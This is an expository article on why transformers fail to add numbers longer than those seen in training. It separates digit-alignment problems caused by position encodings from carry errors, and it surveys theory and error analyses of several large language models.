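# Digit alignment and position encodings as confounds in transformer arithmetic

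## What does adding two numbers require of a transformer?

A transformer is a neural network that processes sequences such as text, and almost all current language models are transformers. Researchers who want to know what procedures these networks learn often train a small one only on addition problems. Addition is suitable because the answers are exact, a short program can generate the problems, and the correct algorithm is known.

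A transformer trained on addition usually adds almost perfectly when the numbers are as long as those in its training data, but fails when they are slightly longer. Correct performance on inputs longer than any seen in training is called length generalization. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, trained a network of about 10.6 million parameters on sums of up to seven digits and found that it could not add eight-digit numbers. When they trained it only on one-digit and three-digit numbers, it failed on both two-digit and four-digit numbers. They attribute the lack of length generalization to the model's inability to truly learn addition.

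The natural reading may be wrong, or at least premature, because adding two numbers requires two different abilities and the experiment doesn't show which one failed.

### Lining up and adding

The school method starts by writing one number under the other, so that digits with the same place value (units, tens, hundreds and so on) share a column. Then, from right to left, the pupil adds the two digits in each column plus any carry, writes down the last digit of the result and carries the rest. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2024) divides the task the same way, into (a) identifying the correct digits of the two operands (the numbers being added) and (b) adding those digits to the preceding carry. Job (a) is digit alignment, and job (b) can be called the column rule.

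The column rule fits in a table with 200 rows, because each column has ten possible digits from the first operand, ten from the second, and either a carry or no carry (10 × 10 × 2 = 200). Each row gives one digit to write and one carry to pass on. A hundred-digit sum uses the same table a hundred times. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, points out that the 10,000 possible sums of two two-digit numbers already contain all 200 cases.

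To align digits, a transformer must look back over a distance that grows without limit as the numbers get longer. In the string 653+049=, the units digit of the first number is five characters before the equals sign. For two n-digit numbers the distance is n + 2, so for ten-digit numbers it is twelve. A procedure learned only on short numbers may have no way to find the right digit in a long one.

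Here is 653 + 49 with the columns lined up properly, and again with 49 pushed one column to the left.

| Column | 653 + 49, aligned | 653 + 49, with 49 shifted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Units | 3 + 9 = 12: write 2, carry 1 | 3 + 0 = 3: write 3 |
| Tens | 5 + 4 + 1 = 10: write 0, carry 1 | 5 + 9 = 14: write 4, carry 1 |
| Hundreds | 6 + 0 + 1 = 7: write 7 | 6 + 4 + 1 = 11: write 1, carry 1 |
| Thousands | nothing | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1: write 1 |
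| Answer | 702 | 1143 |

Every line in the right-hand column is correct arithmetic. The answer, 1143, is what 653 + 490 really comes to; it's just not the sum anybody asked for. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, give a general formula for such answers. For operands A and B and a shift of s columns, the misaligned sum is

$$A \cdot 10^{\max(0,\,s)} + B \cdot 10^{\max(0,\,-s)}$$

so that s = −1 gives 653 + 490 = 1143, and s = 1 gives 6530 + 49 = 6579.

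### How a transformer looks up a digit

A transformer receives text as tokens, which are pieces cut by a separate program. In most experiments on addition, each digit is one token. Large commercial models vary in how they group digits. Bie and colleagues report that GPT-5 receives digits in groups of three from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. They found strong evidence that Gemini 2.5 receives each digit separately.

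These models work by next-token prediction, computing a probability for every possible next token from all the tokens so far. The program running the model picks one (in most of these experiments, the most likely), appends it to the text, and runs the model again. Writing 702 therefore takes three predictions, and the model has to retrieve the right operand digits again for each one.

It does this through attention, the operation that brings information from earlier tokens to the point where the model makes its prediction. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, who introduced the transformer, describe attention in terms of queries, keys and values, and a lookup table is a fair picture of it. Each token yields three vectors (lists of numbers). The query encodes what to look for, the key is the label under which other tokens can find this one, and the value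 is the content they get if they do. The model scores the current token's query against each available key, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and returns the weighted average of the values:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d_k is the dimension of a key, and softmax turns the scores into weights. A mask hides all later tokens. When one key fits the query much better than the others, its token gets nearly all the weight and the output is close to that token's value, but when several keys fit about equally well, the output is a blend of their values.

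To write the tens digit of 653 + 49, then, a transformer needs one query that matches only the 5 and another that matches only the 4. The 4 in 49 stands for forty and the 4 in 490 for four hundred, but both are the same token. The model has to tell them apart by position, and attention has no built-in information about order beyond what the mask provides. Designers therefore add a position encoding, which gives the network information about token order in a form it can use. Position encodings fall into three broad families.

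**Absolute encodings** number the tokens 1, 2, 3 and so on. The model adds the vector for each number, or position ID, to the token's own vector. Vaswani and colleagues computed the position vectors from sine and cosine waves. Other designs learn them in training. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) note in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* that a model with learned vectors has none for positions beyond its training range.

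**Relative encodings** work with the distance between two tokens. Many of them add a term b(i, j) to the attention score between the current token at position i and an earlier token at position j. Rotary encoding, which *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) describes as the most common choice in current attention models, gets there differently. It rotates each query and each key by angles proportional to the token's position. When the model then compares a query with a key, only the difference between the angles matters, and that difference depends on the distance. FIRE, a method from Li, You and colleagues (2023), in *Functional Interpolation for Relative Positions Improves Long Context Transformers*, divides the distance by the position of the current token. In its basic form,

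$$b(i,j) = f\left(\frac{i-j}{i}\right)$$

where f is a small learned network. The fraction stays between 0 and 1 however long the text becomes, so f never receives a number outside the range it met in training. (The full version also takes logarithms and treats short texts separately.)

The third option is to use **no position encoding**. The model can still get order from the causal mask, because the first token can attend only to itself, while the tenth can attend to ten tokens. Kazemnejad and colleagues proved that the first layer of such a network can recover absolute positions from this alone.

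All of these encodings give a token's position in the text but not the power of ten a digit represents, so the network has to infer that power from the positions.

### Reversed format, zero-padding and exact match

People write numbers with the largest place value first, which makes addition harder for a model that writes its answer from left to right. The last digit of an operand can change the first digit of the answer, as 653 + 346 is 999 but 653 + 347 is 1000. Lee and colleagues state as a lemma that an algorithm that outputs the most significant digit first needs access to every digit of both operands before it writes anything. An algorithm that starts from the units needs only one digit from each operand and a carry at each step.

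This is the reason for reversed format, which writes a number with its units digit first. Some teams reverse only the answer, so 653 + 49 = 702 becomes 653 + 49 = 207. Others also reverse the operands (356 + 94 = 207). In three-digit addition, Lee and colleagues' network levelled off slightly above 85% accuracy with ordinary answers, even after 10,000 training examples. With reversed answers, it learned the task perfectly from about 2,500 examples.

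Models that write the sum in the ordinary order can usually get it right with a rough guess about the carry. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) finds that language models predict the carry from the next column alone. This is usually enough, but they go wrong when the digits in that column add up to 9, because the carry then depends on columns further to the right.

Reversing the output digits lets a transformer use the school method of addition, but doesn't guarantee that it will learn that method, or that it will learn the digits in the school's order. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) finds that, in sums of four numbers, transformers learn the most significant digit first during training, whatever order they write the answer in.

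Zero-padding adds leading zeros so that numbers have equal length. *Position Coupling* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with the same sum, turning 653 + 49 = 702 into 653 + 049 = 0702, or 2070 with the answer reversed. Without padding, the distance from an answer digit back to the matching digit in the first operand depends on the length of the second operand. Padding gives both operands the same length n, so n alone determines the layout. But n still varies between problems, so the distances still change when the numbers get longer.

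Most results in this field are exact-match scores. Under exact match, one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong, as *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (McLeish, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) notes. For 653 + 49 = 702, the answers 703, 1143 and 9 all score zero. The measure is also harsher on longer answers. A model that gets each digit right 99% of the time, independently, would get every digit of a 101-digit answer right only about 36% of the time.

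### Two causes, one score

Suppose a network has the column rule perfectly, all 200 cases, but loses track of the columns once the numbers are longer than those in its training data. Its exact-match score on long numbers will be about zero. A network that has no rule and has only memorized short sums will also score about zero. If the test is meant to detect a missing rule, losing track of the columns is therefore a confound, meaning a second cause that could produce the same result as the cause being tested.

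Shintani's experiment comes close to isolating the effect of digit position. He trained a one-layer network on two-digit addition, with all 200 column cases in the data, and it reached 92% exact match. He then gave it the same sums in a three-digit layout, such as 049+007=0056 instead of 49+07=056. Exact match fell to 0.08%, even though the new layout introduced no new column cases.

The same kind of collapse can happen without arithmetic. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) describes a small transformer trained only to copy the token three places back, on lengths up to 16. At length 48, the version with rotary encoding was still perfect, while the version with learned absolute positions had dropped to 37% of tokens correct.

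Lee and colleagues' examples support the same conclusion. They trained one network to write out its working on numbers of up to three digits, then gave it 8465 + 3541. The network copied the operands as 846 and 351, dropping the 5 from the first and the 4 from the second, and so paired the tens digit of the first number with the units digit of the second. It then added the resulting columns correctly (6 + 1 = 7, 4 + 5 = 9, 8 + 3 = 11) and answered 1197. The column sums in the paper's other traces of four-digit problems are also correct, but digits or whole columns drop out between one line and the next. These errors don't suggest that the network lacks the column rule, although a handful of traces from one small network can't establish how often this happens.

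Still, papers in this literature often draw conclusions about a model's algorithm from its failures. *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) calls length generalization a sharp probe of whether a transformer has learned an algorithm or a shortcut tied to particular lengths. Cho and colleagues write that a lack of it is evidence that models do not genuinely understand the structure of a task. Bie and colleagues infer from the errors of large commercial models on sums of up to 100 digits that those models have not found reliable implementations of addition. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) infers reliance on surface patterns from a different kind of failure, on sums with unfamiliar symbols or swapped operands. The survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the drop in accuracy beyond the trained length to position encoding,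 but classifies it as a purely procedural failure, along with cases where the model has not learned the algorithm.

Lining up the columns is part of addition, so a network that can't do it for long numbers can't add long numbers. That is enough for someone who only wants to know whether to trust the output. Someone who wants to understand the mechanism also needs to know whether the network has a general column rule but can't find the digits to apply it to, or has only memorized a mapping for short numbers. The two problems call for different repairs. Zhou and colleagues regard finding the digits as the main obstacle to length generalization, and McLeish and colleagues start from the same hypothesis. If they are right, it should be possible to fix a failing network by marking place value for it, which index hints, position coupling and Abacus embeddings each try to do.

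A network that fails because of layout may also have learned a faulty rule for addition. When Shintani added three-digit layouts of the same small sums to the training data, exact match on that layout rose to 44%, but it stayed at zero on genuine three-digit sums with no carry into the hundreds. The network had been using the hundreds place only to flag that a carry had arrived, with no proper digit there. It had both problems, and a score of zero can't distinguish that from either problem alone. The wrong answers can be more informative. For 653 + 49, an output of 1143 suggests a shifted column, and 692 suggests a lost carry.

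## Why do ordinary position encodings lose track of place value?

The relation between a digit's position in the text and its place value changes whenever the numbers get longer.

### How far back is the matching digit?

Take two n-digit numbers with everything in reversed format, so that 653 + 049 = 0702 becomes 356+940=2070. Number the columns k = 0 for units, k = 1 for tens and so on. The first operand's digit in column k is then at position k + 1, the second operand's digit in the same column is at n + 2 + k, and the equals sign is at 2n + 2. A transformer predicts each token from the one before it, so it works out the answer digit for column k at position 2n + 2 + k. From there, the distances back to the two matching digits are

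$$(2n+2+k)-(k+1)=2n+1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad (2n+2+k)-(n+2+k)=n$$

In 356+940=2070, the network predicts the answer's tens digit when it reads the 2 before it. Counting back from that 2, the 5 is seven places away and the 4 is three places away, matching the formula for n = 3.

| Digits in each operand | Distance to the first operand's digit | Distance to the second operand's digit | Tokens in the whole problem |
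| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 12 |
| 10 | 21 | 10 | 33 |
| 11 | 23 | 11 | 36 |
| 20 | 41 | 20 | 63 |

The column number k cancels out, so the same pair of distances applies to every column of a problem. A network trained on numbers of up to ten digits therefore needs only ten pairs, the largest being 21 and 10. It could learn the formula or memorize the ten pairs. Both would fit the training data equally well, but only the formula works for longer numbers.

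Suppose the network uses the distances from ten-digit numbers on eleven-digit numbers. It looks 21 and 10 places back when it should look 23 and 11 places back, so it adds a digit of the first operand that is two columns too high to a digit of the second that is one column too high. On twenty-digit numbers, it would compute the tens digit of the answer by adding the units digit of the second operand to the twelfth digit of that same operand.

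Other layouts don't avoid the problem. If only the answer is reversed, as in Cho and colleagues' experiments, the two distances are n + 2 + 2k and 2k + 1. These now differ from column to column and still reach new values when n grows.

### Absolute positions

With absolute encodings, training on problems of up to ten digits covers only position IDs 1 to 33. In a twenty-digit problem the equals sign has ID 42, so every digit of the answer has an ID that never occurred in training. If the position vectors are learned, the ones for those IDs are still at their random starting values. Some of the trained IDs are also rare. If the training lengths are spread evenly from one to ten digits, IDs 31 to 33 occur only in the ten-digit problems, which are a tenth of the data.

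An ID's meaning also depends on n. ID 12 belongs to the last digit of the answer when n = 3, to the equals sign when n = 5, and to the units digit of the second operand when n = 10.

Vectors computed from sine and cosine waves exist for every position, but models that use them can still do poorly on sequences longer than those they were trained on. Kazemnejad and colleagues used such vectors as the absolute encoding when they compared five kinds of encoding on ten tasks, including addition. They trained on lengths up to 20 and tested up to 40, and absolute encoding was among the worst at the longer lengths. *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* gives a possible reason. It proves that some setting of a sine-and-cosine attention head can find a token at a fixed distance at every length, but fitting the head on short sequences doesn't find that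 setting. On the task of attending to the previous token, the fitted head was right on 45% of the new positions at length 60 and 34% at length 128.

Untrained vectors can't be the whole explanation, because networks fail even when every vector has been trained. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Hattie Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) filled the network's input with several unrelated problems and shifted them so that any problem could start at any ID. On addition problems five or more tokens longer than the training data, accuracy was no better than chance. The answers weren't reversed in that test, so carries may have contributed to the failure. But Cho and colleagues got poor length generalization with randomly chosen starting IDs even when they used reversed answers and zero-padding, which make carries easy.

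### Relative distances

With a relative encoding, it doesn't matter where the problem starts, but a twenty-digit sum still requires the network to pick out a digit 41 places back. A network trained on ten-digit sums has never done that, because the longest distance between any two tokens in those problems is 32.

Each scheme handles unfamiliar distances differently. The language model T5 learns a value for each distance up to a threshold and gives all longer distances the same value, so past the threshold the network can't distinguish 40 places from 41 by distance alone. ALiBi favours recent tokens by subtracting a penalty that grows linearly with distance. *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* proves that a single ALiBi head can't use distance to single out a digit in the middle of the text, because a linear score is highest at one end. Rotary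 encoding turns an unfamiliar distance into a combination of angles that did not occur in training. FIRE uses the ratio of distance to position, which stays between 0 and 1. In its basic form, however, the gap between neighbouring digits, measured from the equals sign, shrinks from 1/22 for ten-digit numbers to 1/42 for twenty-digit numbers, so the network has to make finer distinctions than it did in training.

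In Kazemnejad and colleagues' comparison, T5's relative bias table generalized best of the four explicit encodings, and ALiBi ranked in the middle. Rotary generalized poorly and behaved more like an absolute encoding than like the other relative ones.

### No encoding

A transformer with no position encoding has to infer token order from the causal mask, and a single layer can't do that well enough to add. Cho and colleagues prove this by examining attention at the equals sign, where each head scores its query against the key of every token so far. Without position information, a token's key and value depend only on which symbol it is, so every 5 gets the same score wherever it stands. The head then sums the weighted values, and the order of the terms doesn't change the sum. The rest of the layer works on the current token alone, so it can't recover the order.

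So the network must predict the same first answer digit for 653+049= as for 356+940=, or for any other rearrangement that leaves the equals sign at the end. Once that digit is added, the two texts still contain the same symbols and end in the same one, so the second answer digit must match too. This repeats for every later digit, so the network gives both problems the same answer.

The digits 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be arranged into 24 two-digit addition problems, with sums of 37, 46, 55, 64 and 73. The most common sum is 55, which occurs eight times. A one-layer network that receives the symbols as an unordered collection has to give the same answer to all 24 problems, so it gets at most a third right. Cho and colleagues wrote a program that does this count for all problems of a given length. The best possible exact match is 33% for two-digit numbers, 6.2% for three-digit numbers, 1% for four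 and 0.13% for five (0.124% in the program's printed output). Reversed format and index hints would not raise these limits, because the network would still receive the symbols without their order.

The proof doesn't extend to deeper networks. Kazemnejad and colleagues prove that a first layer can recover absolute positions from the mask and that later layers can turn these into relative distances. For example, a head can recover a position by spreading its attention evenly over all tokens so far. A marker at the start of the text then gets 1/20 of the attention at position 20 and 1/21 at position 21, a difference of 0.0024. At positions 40 and 41 the difference is only 0.0006, so later layers get a weaker signal at the positions they weren't trained on.

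Networks without a position encoding ranked first in Kazemnejad and colleagues' comparison over ten tasks, but they generalized poorly on addition in Cho and colleagues' tests. These findings are compatible because an overall ranking doesn't show how well the top network does on any one task.

In *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, to write a number's digits in reverse order. Removing the position encoding let it handle numbers about two digits longer. But a network trained from scratch without the encoding did badly when the number was one digit repeated, such as 777777777, even at nine digits, which was within its training range. It had apparently been telling the digits apart by what they were, which doesn't work when they are all the same.

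### The RASP-L conjecture

Each encoding fails differently, but with all of them the network has to work out n, calculate a distance from it and look that far back. Zhou and colleagues explain in general terms why transformers don't learn to do this.

They start from RASP, a programming language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in 2021 to describe what transformers can compute. A RASP program can apply a function to each token separately. It can also compare each token with the others and average the values of those that match, much as attention does. There are no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Zhou and colleagues cut the language down to a version they call RASP-L, for "learnable". Their conjecture is that a transformer trained to near-perfect accuracy on short inputs will probably generalize to longer ones under three conditions:

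1. A single transformer can perform the task at every length.
2. The task has a short RASP-L program.
3. The training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them while failing on longer inputs.

For addition, the most important restriction in RASP-L is on indices, the numbers that give each token's position. Ordinary RASP programs can do any arithmetic on indices, such as dividing one by two, but RASP-L programs can only check which of two indices is larger or step to the next or previous one. Zhou and colleagues impose this restriction because arithmetic on positions doesn't generalize from one length to another. A network could learn position vectors that let it halve or subtract positions up to 20, but Zhou and colleagues see no natural representation that would still work at 50. They consider this a prominent feature of the usual experimental set-up, not a fundamental limit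 of transformers.

Two versions of a copying task show the effect. In the easy version, no symbol occurs twice in the input, so the network can find the symbol it has just written there and copy the next one without any arithmetic. Networks trained on sequences of up to 40 symbols copied sequences of 50 perfectly. In the hard version, there are only two different symbols, so the last one written could match dozens of places. The network has to calculate where it is in the sequence, and it failed on longer inputs.

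Addition resembles the hard version because "look 2n + 1 places back" requires arithmetic on indices. A program could try to avoid this by finding the digit it used for the previous column and stepping to the next one, but a long number contains many copies of the same ten digits, so a digit's value isn't enough to identify which copy was used. Zhou and colleagues call these obstacles, locating the middle of the problem and looking up the right operand digits, the most prohibitive part of the task.

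The column rule is much less of a problem. In ordinary order, the carry moves from right to left while the answer is written from left to right, which requires a long program. In reversed format, the program can work out the carry from the answer digit it has just written. If the operand digits were 5 and 4 and the answer digit is 0, the column must have come to 10, so it produces a carry. When Zhou and colleagues also supplied index hints, they could write a short program for the whole task. On this account, alignment keeps reversed addition from having a short program when there are no hints.

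The conjecture fitted the results on all seven tasks in the main experiments. Models generalized on the four tasks with short programs (counting, finding the most common symbol, sorting and copying without repeats) but not on addition, copying with repeats or parity (deciding whether the number of 1s is odd or even). The conjecture is still only a rule for predicting results, and Zhou and colleagues don't claim that a trained network contains anything like the RASP-L program. They also counted a task as hard when they couldn't write a short program for it, which doesn't prove that none exists.

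### From RASP-L to later theories

In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) set out to turn the conjecture into a theorem. They point out that nobody had fully defined RASP-L, so it was hard to prove that any task lies outside it. They replace real training with an idealized procedure. For each length n, it picks a transformer that is correct on all inputs up to length n/2 and close to the simplest such transformer, by a specific measure of simplicity. They prove that for a certain class of tasks, once n is large enough, this transformer is also correct on all inputs up to length n.

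Whether a task belongs to the class depends on how it uses position. A solution may use position vectors that repeat with a fixed period, for example to tell odd positions from even ones. It may also let attention depend on distance, but only within a window of fixed size. A lookup 2n + 1 places back falls outside any fixed window once n is large enough, so a solution can't do it by position alone under these rules.

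Huang and colleagues show that particular tasks belong to the class by using C-RASP, a language whose programs count how many earlier tokens have some property and compare the counts. C-RASP has largely replaced RASP-L in theoretical work. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) use it to study transformers that write out their reasoning. They identify two obstacles to length generalization, copying arbitrary strings and retrieving a token by its position. Digit alignment is an example of the second. They expect similar failures with rotary encoding and ALiBi, because other researchers have shown that C-RASP with positions can also describe transformers that use those encodings.

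A theorem about sufficiently long training inputs may be a poor guide to a real training run. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*. Parity is not in C-RASP, but it is for any fixed k if strings are restricted to at most k copies of the counted symbol. The theory therefore predicts that transformers will generalize on restricted parity, yet in experiments they fail at k = 50. The paper attributes the failure to too little data. Its upper bound on the number of examples needed grows exponentially with k for restricted parity, but only polynomially for the easier task of checking whether there are more than k copies. A network that fails on long inputs may therefore have had far too few examples, so its failure doesn't prove that the task is outside the learnable class.

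*A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* studies one attention head that uses only position. The method is to fit the head on short sequences, apply it unchanged to longer ones, and count how often its attention still peaks on the right token. If the head has a single clear peak, a relative encoding lets it keep finding a token at a fixed distance, such as "three back", and a learned absolute encoding lets it keep finding a token at a fixed place, such as "the first token". Neither can follow a distance that grows with the length of the input. Copying is the paper's main example, since the distance back to the symbol to be copied is constant within a sequence but larger in longer ones. The same is true of the distances 2n + 1 and n, which are constant within a sequence and grow with n.

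The paper tested the theory on small transformers trained on sequences of up to 20 tokens, with 35 combinations of encoding and task. The measure perfectly separated the six combinations that generalized from the 29 that didn't. The tasks did not include addition, and the main theorem doesn't cover it, because the theorem assumes that token identity gives no help. In an addition problem, a network might use the plus and equals signs as landmarks. The theorem does rule out a head of this kind that finds the digits by distance alone.

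### Two early attempts to loosen the dependence on position

In 2023 two teams tried to stop networks from tying what they learned to particular positions, without telling them anything about place value.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers*, traced the failures to position values outside the training range, and noted that relative encodings have the same problem. At each training step they drew random position IDs between 1 and 2,048, sorted them and assigned them to the tokens in order. Five tokens might get the IDs 12, 230, 231, 907 and 1,640. Over many steps the network trains on the whole range of IDs while the sequences stay short.

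The models trained on lengths up to 40 and were tested on lengths from 41 to 500. Accuracy rose by an average of 12 percentage points across 15 tasks. With a relative encoding, accuracy at reversing a string rose from 58% to 95%. Binary addition improved much less, from 54% to 64.5%, where guessing would give 50%.

The method may do little for addition because random gaps remove exact distances. If the IDs skip unpredictably, "21 back" no longer picks out a particular digit, and only the order of the tokens remains. The result doesn't isolate the effect of alignment, though, because these networks wrote all the answer digits at once and so couldn't use one to work out the carry for the next. Ruoss and colleagues also mention that attention becomes less sharply focused in longer texts. For example, if the right digit's attention score is 5 higher than every other token's, that digit gets 88%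 of the attention at the equals sign with ten-digit numbers, 78% with twenty-digit numbers and 42% with hundred-digit numbers, because more tokens share the rest.

Shen and colleagues changed the text rather than the encoding. They fine-tuned a pretrained GPT-2 small on sums of two to ten digits, with the working written out column by column. In one version, they inserted spaces at random between characters to make the digits' positions unpredictable. In another, the network copied out the digits still to be added before each step, which kept the next pair nearby. The table gives accuracy on 100 problems at each length.

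| Format of the working | 10 digits | 11 digits | 12 digits | 13 digits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random spaces | 100% | 99% | 9% | 0% |
| Remaining digits copied at each step | 100% | 100% | 96% | 55% |

Random spaces thus let the network handle one extra digit. Copying the remaining digits let it handle more, but only if the network was pretrained. For networks trained from scratch, Shen and colleagues replaced the position encoding with a random tag on every token, which lets the network tell one 7 from another. This worked about as well as copying the remaining digits. That result also fits the two copying tasks, where networks generalized only when no symbol was repeated.

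With the plain format, when given numbers of more than ten digits, the network left some digits out and wrote only ten steps. On 90894030287 + 67924160281, it began correctly with 7 + 1 = 8. The tens column should have been 8 + 8, but the network skipped the 8 in the first operand and wrote 2 + 8 = 10. It then skipped the hundreds digit of the second operand, which brought the columns back into line, and paired all the remaining digits correctly. Every column sum it wrote was right, but its answer was 15881819108, one digit shorter than the true sum, 158818190568.

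## Do wrong answers look like shifted columns or like bad carries?

In the last example, the network's written working shows exactly where the columns slipped. Most models write only the sum, so researchers calculate the answer each fault would produce and check whether the model gave it. A shifted operand usually changes most of the sum's digits, while a lost carry often changes only one or two.

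### Networks trained on ten digits

In their 2024 study of data formats and position encodings, Zhou and colleagues trained networks on sums of up to ten digits and examined the networks' errors on eleven-digit sums. The networks often added digits that were next to the correct ones. A network would make this error if it took digits from ten places back instead of eleven.

The team then tried writing matching digits side by side, units first, so that 653 + 049 = 702 becomes 39,54,60=207. This format matches the operands' digits for the network, but the network still has to find the right pair for each digit of the answer. Length generalization didn't improve, and the error moved to neighbouring positions in the answer. Matching two operands is therefore only part of the difficulty, because the networks also failed to find the right pair in a single row.

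The same paper separately analyzes networks trained with index hints, which are markers that give digits of equal place value the same label. These networks made errors about equally often with and without a carry. About half the columns in a long random sum receive a carry, so if errors were counted by column, they would split about evenly when carries made no difference. Zhou and colleagues conclude that carries aren't a major obstacle to length generalization.

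That conclusion holds for networks that have hints and write in reversed format, which makes carries easy. We can infer little from it about the networks that added neighbouring digits, because a network that adds the wrong digits will usually get the wrong carries too.

With hints, the errors also look different. Zhou and colleagues examined hundred-digit sums by networks that used FIRE, the encoding based on the ratio of distance to position. Excluding two runs that scored close to zero, more than 90% of the errors were single wrong digits, spread fairly evenly along the number. A network that had misaligned the columns would have got most of the following digits wrong. Networks with other encodings still had trouble with position, even with hints. They failed to identify where the addition started or ended, and stopped writing too early.

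### Two tests for wrong answers

Bie and colleagues sorted the errors of large models in a similar way, but with explicit tests. They examined Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B. For each length from 1 to 100 digits, they drew 100 random pairs of numbers, for a total of 10,000 sums per model. They prompted each model to write only the sum. They graded leniently, ignoring commas and accepting any reply that contained the correct number.

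Every model's accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer, and most models were already making errors at 20 digits. A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code did much better, because it usually calculated the sum with a short program. It made errors when it didn't use the program or when it miscopied the result.

To detect misalignment, Bie and colleagues calculated the misaligned sum for every shift of one to ten columns in either direction. They counted an answer as a misalignment error if its first six digits matched those of any of these 20 sums, unless the answer was simply a copy of one operand. For 555555 + 123456, whose correct sum is 679011, the smallest shifts give these results:

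| Shift | Misaligned sum | First six digits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | 555555 + 12345600 = 12901155 | 129011 |
| −1 | 555555 + 1234560 = 1790115 | 179011 |
| 1 | 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006 | 567900 |
| 2 | 55555500 + 123456 = 55678956 | 556789 |

Requiring a six-digit match is a compromise. A longer match would be rare because models tend to make further mistakes as they write, and a shorter one could easily occur by chance. A random answer would match one of 20 six-digit openings about 0.002% of the time.

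The other test looks for errors at close carries. A close carry is a column whose correct total, including any carry it receives, is 9 or 10. At 9 the column just fails to produce a carry, and at 10 it just produces one. Bie and colleagues read each answer from left to right, as the model writes it, and looked only at the first wrong digit. They counted a close carry error in two cases:

- The digit is one too large and the column to its right totals 9.
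- The digit is one too small and the column to its right totals 10.

In 653 + 49 = 702, the tens column totals 10 (5 + 4 + 1), and the first digit of the wrong answer 692 is one too small, so 692 counts. In 199 + 199 = 398, the middle column totals 19, which is far from the borderline, so no wrong answer to that sum can count.

Accidental matches are uncommon here too. About a fifth of all columns are close carries, and a random wrong digit has a one-in-nine chance of being off by one in the required direction, so about 2% of random first errors would pass the test.

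Bie and colleagues also set aside "runaway" answers, which are at least 50% longer than the correct sum and sometimes run to thousands of digits. They checked for runaway answers first, then for misalignment, then for close carries. The order makes little difference because, across all the models, only 543 answers passed both the misalignment and close carry tests, while 8,081 passed only the misalignment test and 9,347 passed only the close carry test.

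### Which error is more common?

Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close carry errors, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were misalignment errors. Together, the two types accounted for more than half of every model's errors.

| Model | Errors that fit either type | Most common shift | Digits per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 1 column | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | 3 columns | up to 3 |
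| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 3 columns | up to 3 |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | varies in direction | up to 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 1 column | 1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 1 column | 1 |

Edit distance, a cruder measure that doesn't depend on classifying the errors, supports the division into two types. It is the number of single-digit changes, insertions and deletions needed to turn one number into another. Bie and colleagues calculated the edit distance between each wrong answer and the correct one for sums of 40 to 80 digits. For most models, the distances formed two clusters. Close carry errors made up much of the cluster of small distances, and misalignment errors made up much of the cluster of large distances.

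Carry mistakes were also concentrated where the column total was close to the threshold for carrying. Bie and colleagues tabulated the first wrong digit against the total of the column to its right, and the two combinations that define a close carry error were far more common than any others. The models rarely missed a carry from a column that totalled 15, for example.

The errors from GPT-5 and Gemma 3 27B don't fit the scheme as well. More than a third of GPT-5's errors and over 44% of Gemma's were either runaway answers or something the tests couldn't identify.

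### Tokens of several digits

GPT-5 sometimes added longer numbers more accurately than shorter ones. Its accuracy was noticeably higher when the number of digits was a multiple of three, especially for long numbers. Bie and colleagues link this to GPT-5's tokenizer, which splits numbers into three-digit tokens and leaves a shorter token at the end when the length isn't a multiple of three.

This grouping makes a token's place value depend on the length of the number. The token 123 counts thousands in 123456, ten-thousands in 1234567, and hundred-thousands in 12345678. The tokens match the comma-separated groups, and are all the same size, only when the number's length is a multiple of three.

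To check the other models for the same rhythm, Bie and colleagues used a Fourier transform, which breaks a fluctuating curve into regular waves. They applied it to the misalignment rate at each length. GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 all showed a strong wave that repeated every three digits. The Gemini and Gemma models, which receive each digit separately, did not. (Anthropic doesn't appear to describe how Claude groups digits, but its token-counting service reports one token for every three digits, rounded up.)

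The size of the shifts supports the same conclusion. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 most often shifted digits by three columns, and the Gemini and Gemma models by one, which in both cases is the width of one full token. Bie and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment in which Singh and Strouse added separators so that GPT-4 received digits in groups counted from the right, and its accuracy improved.

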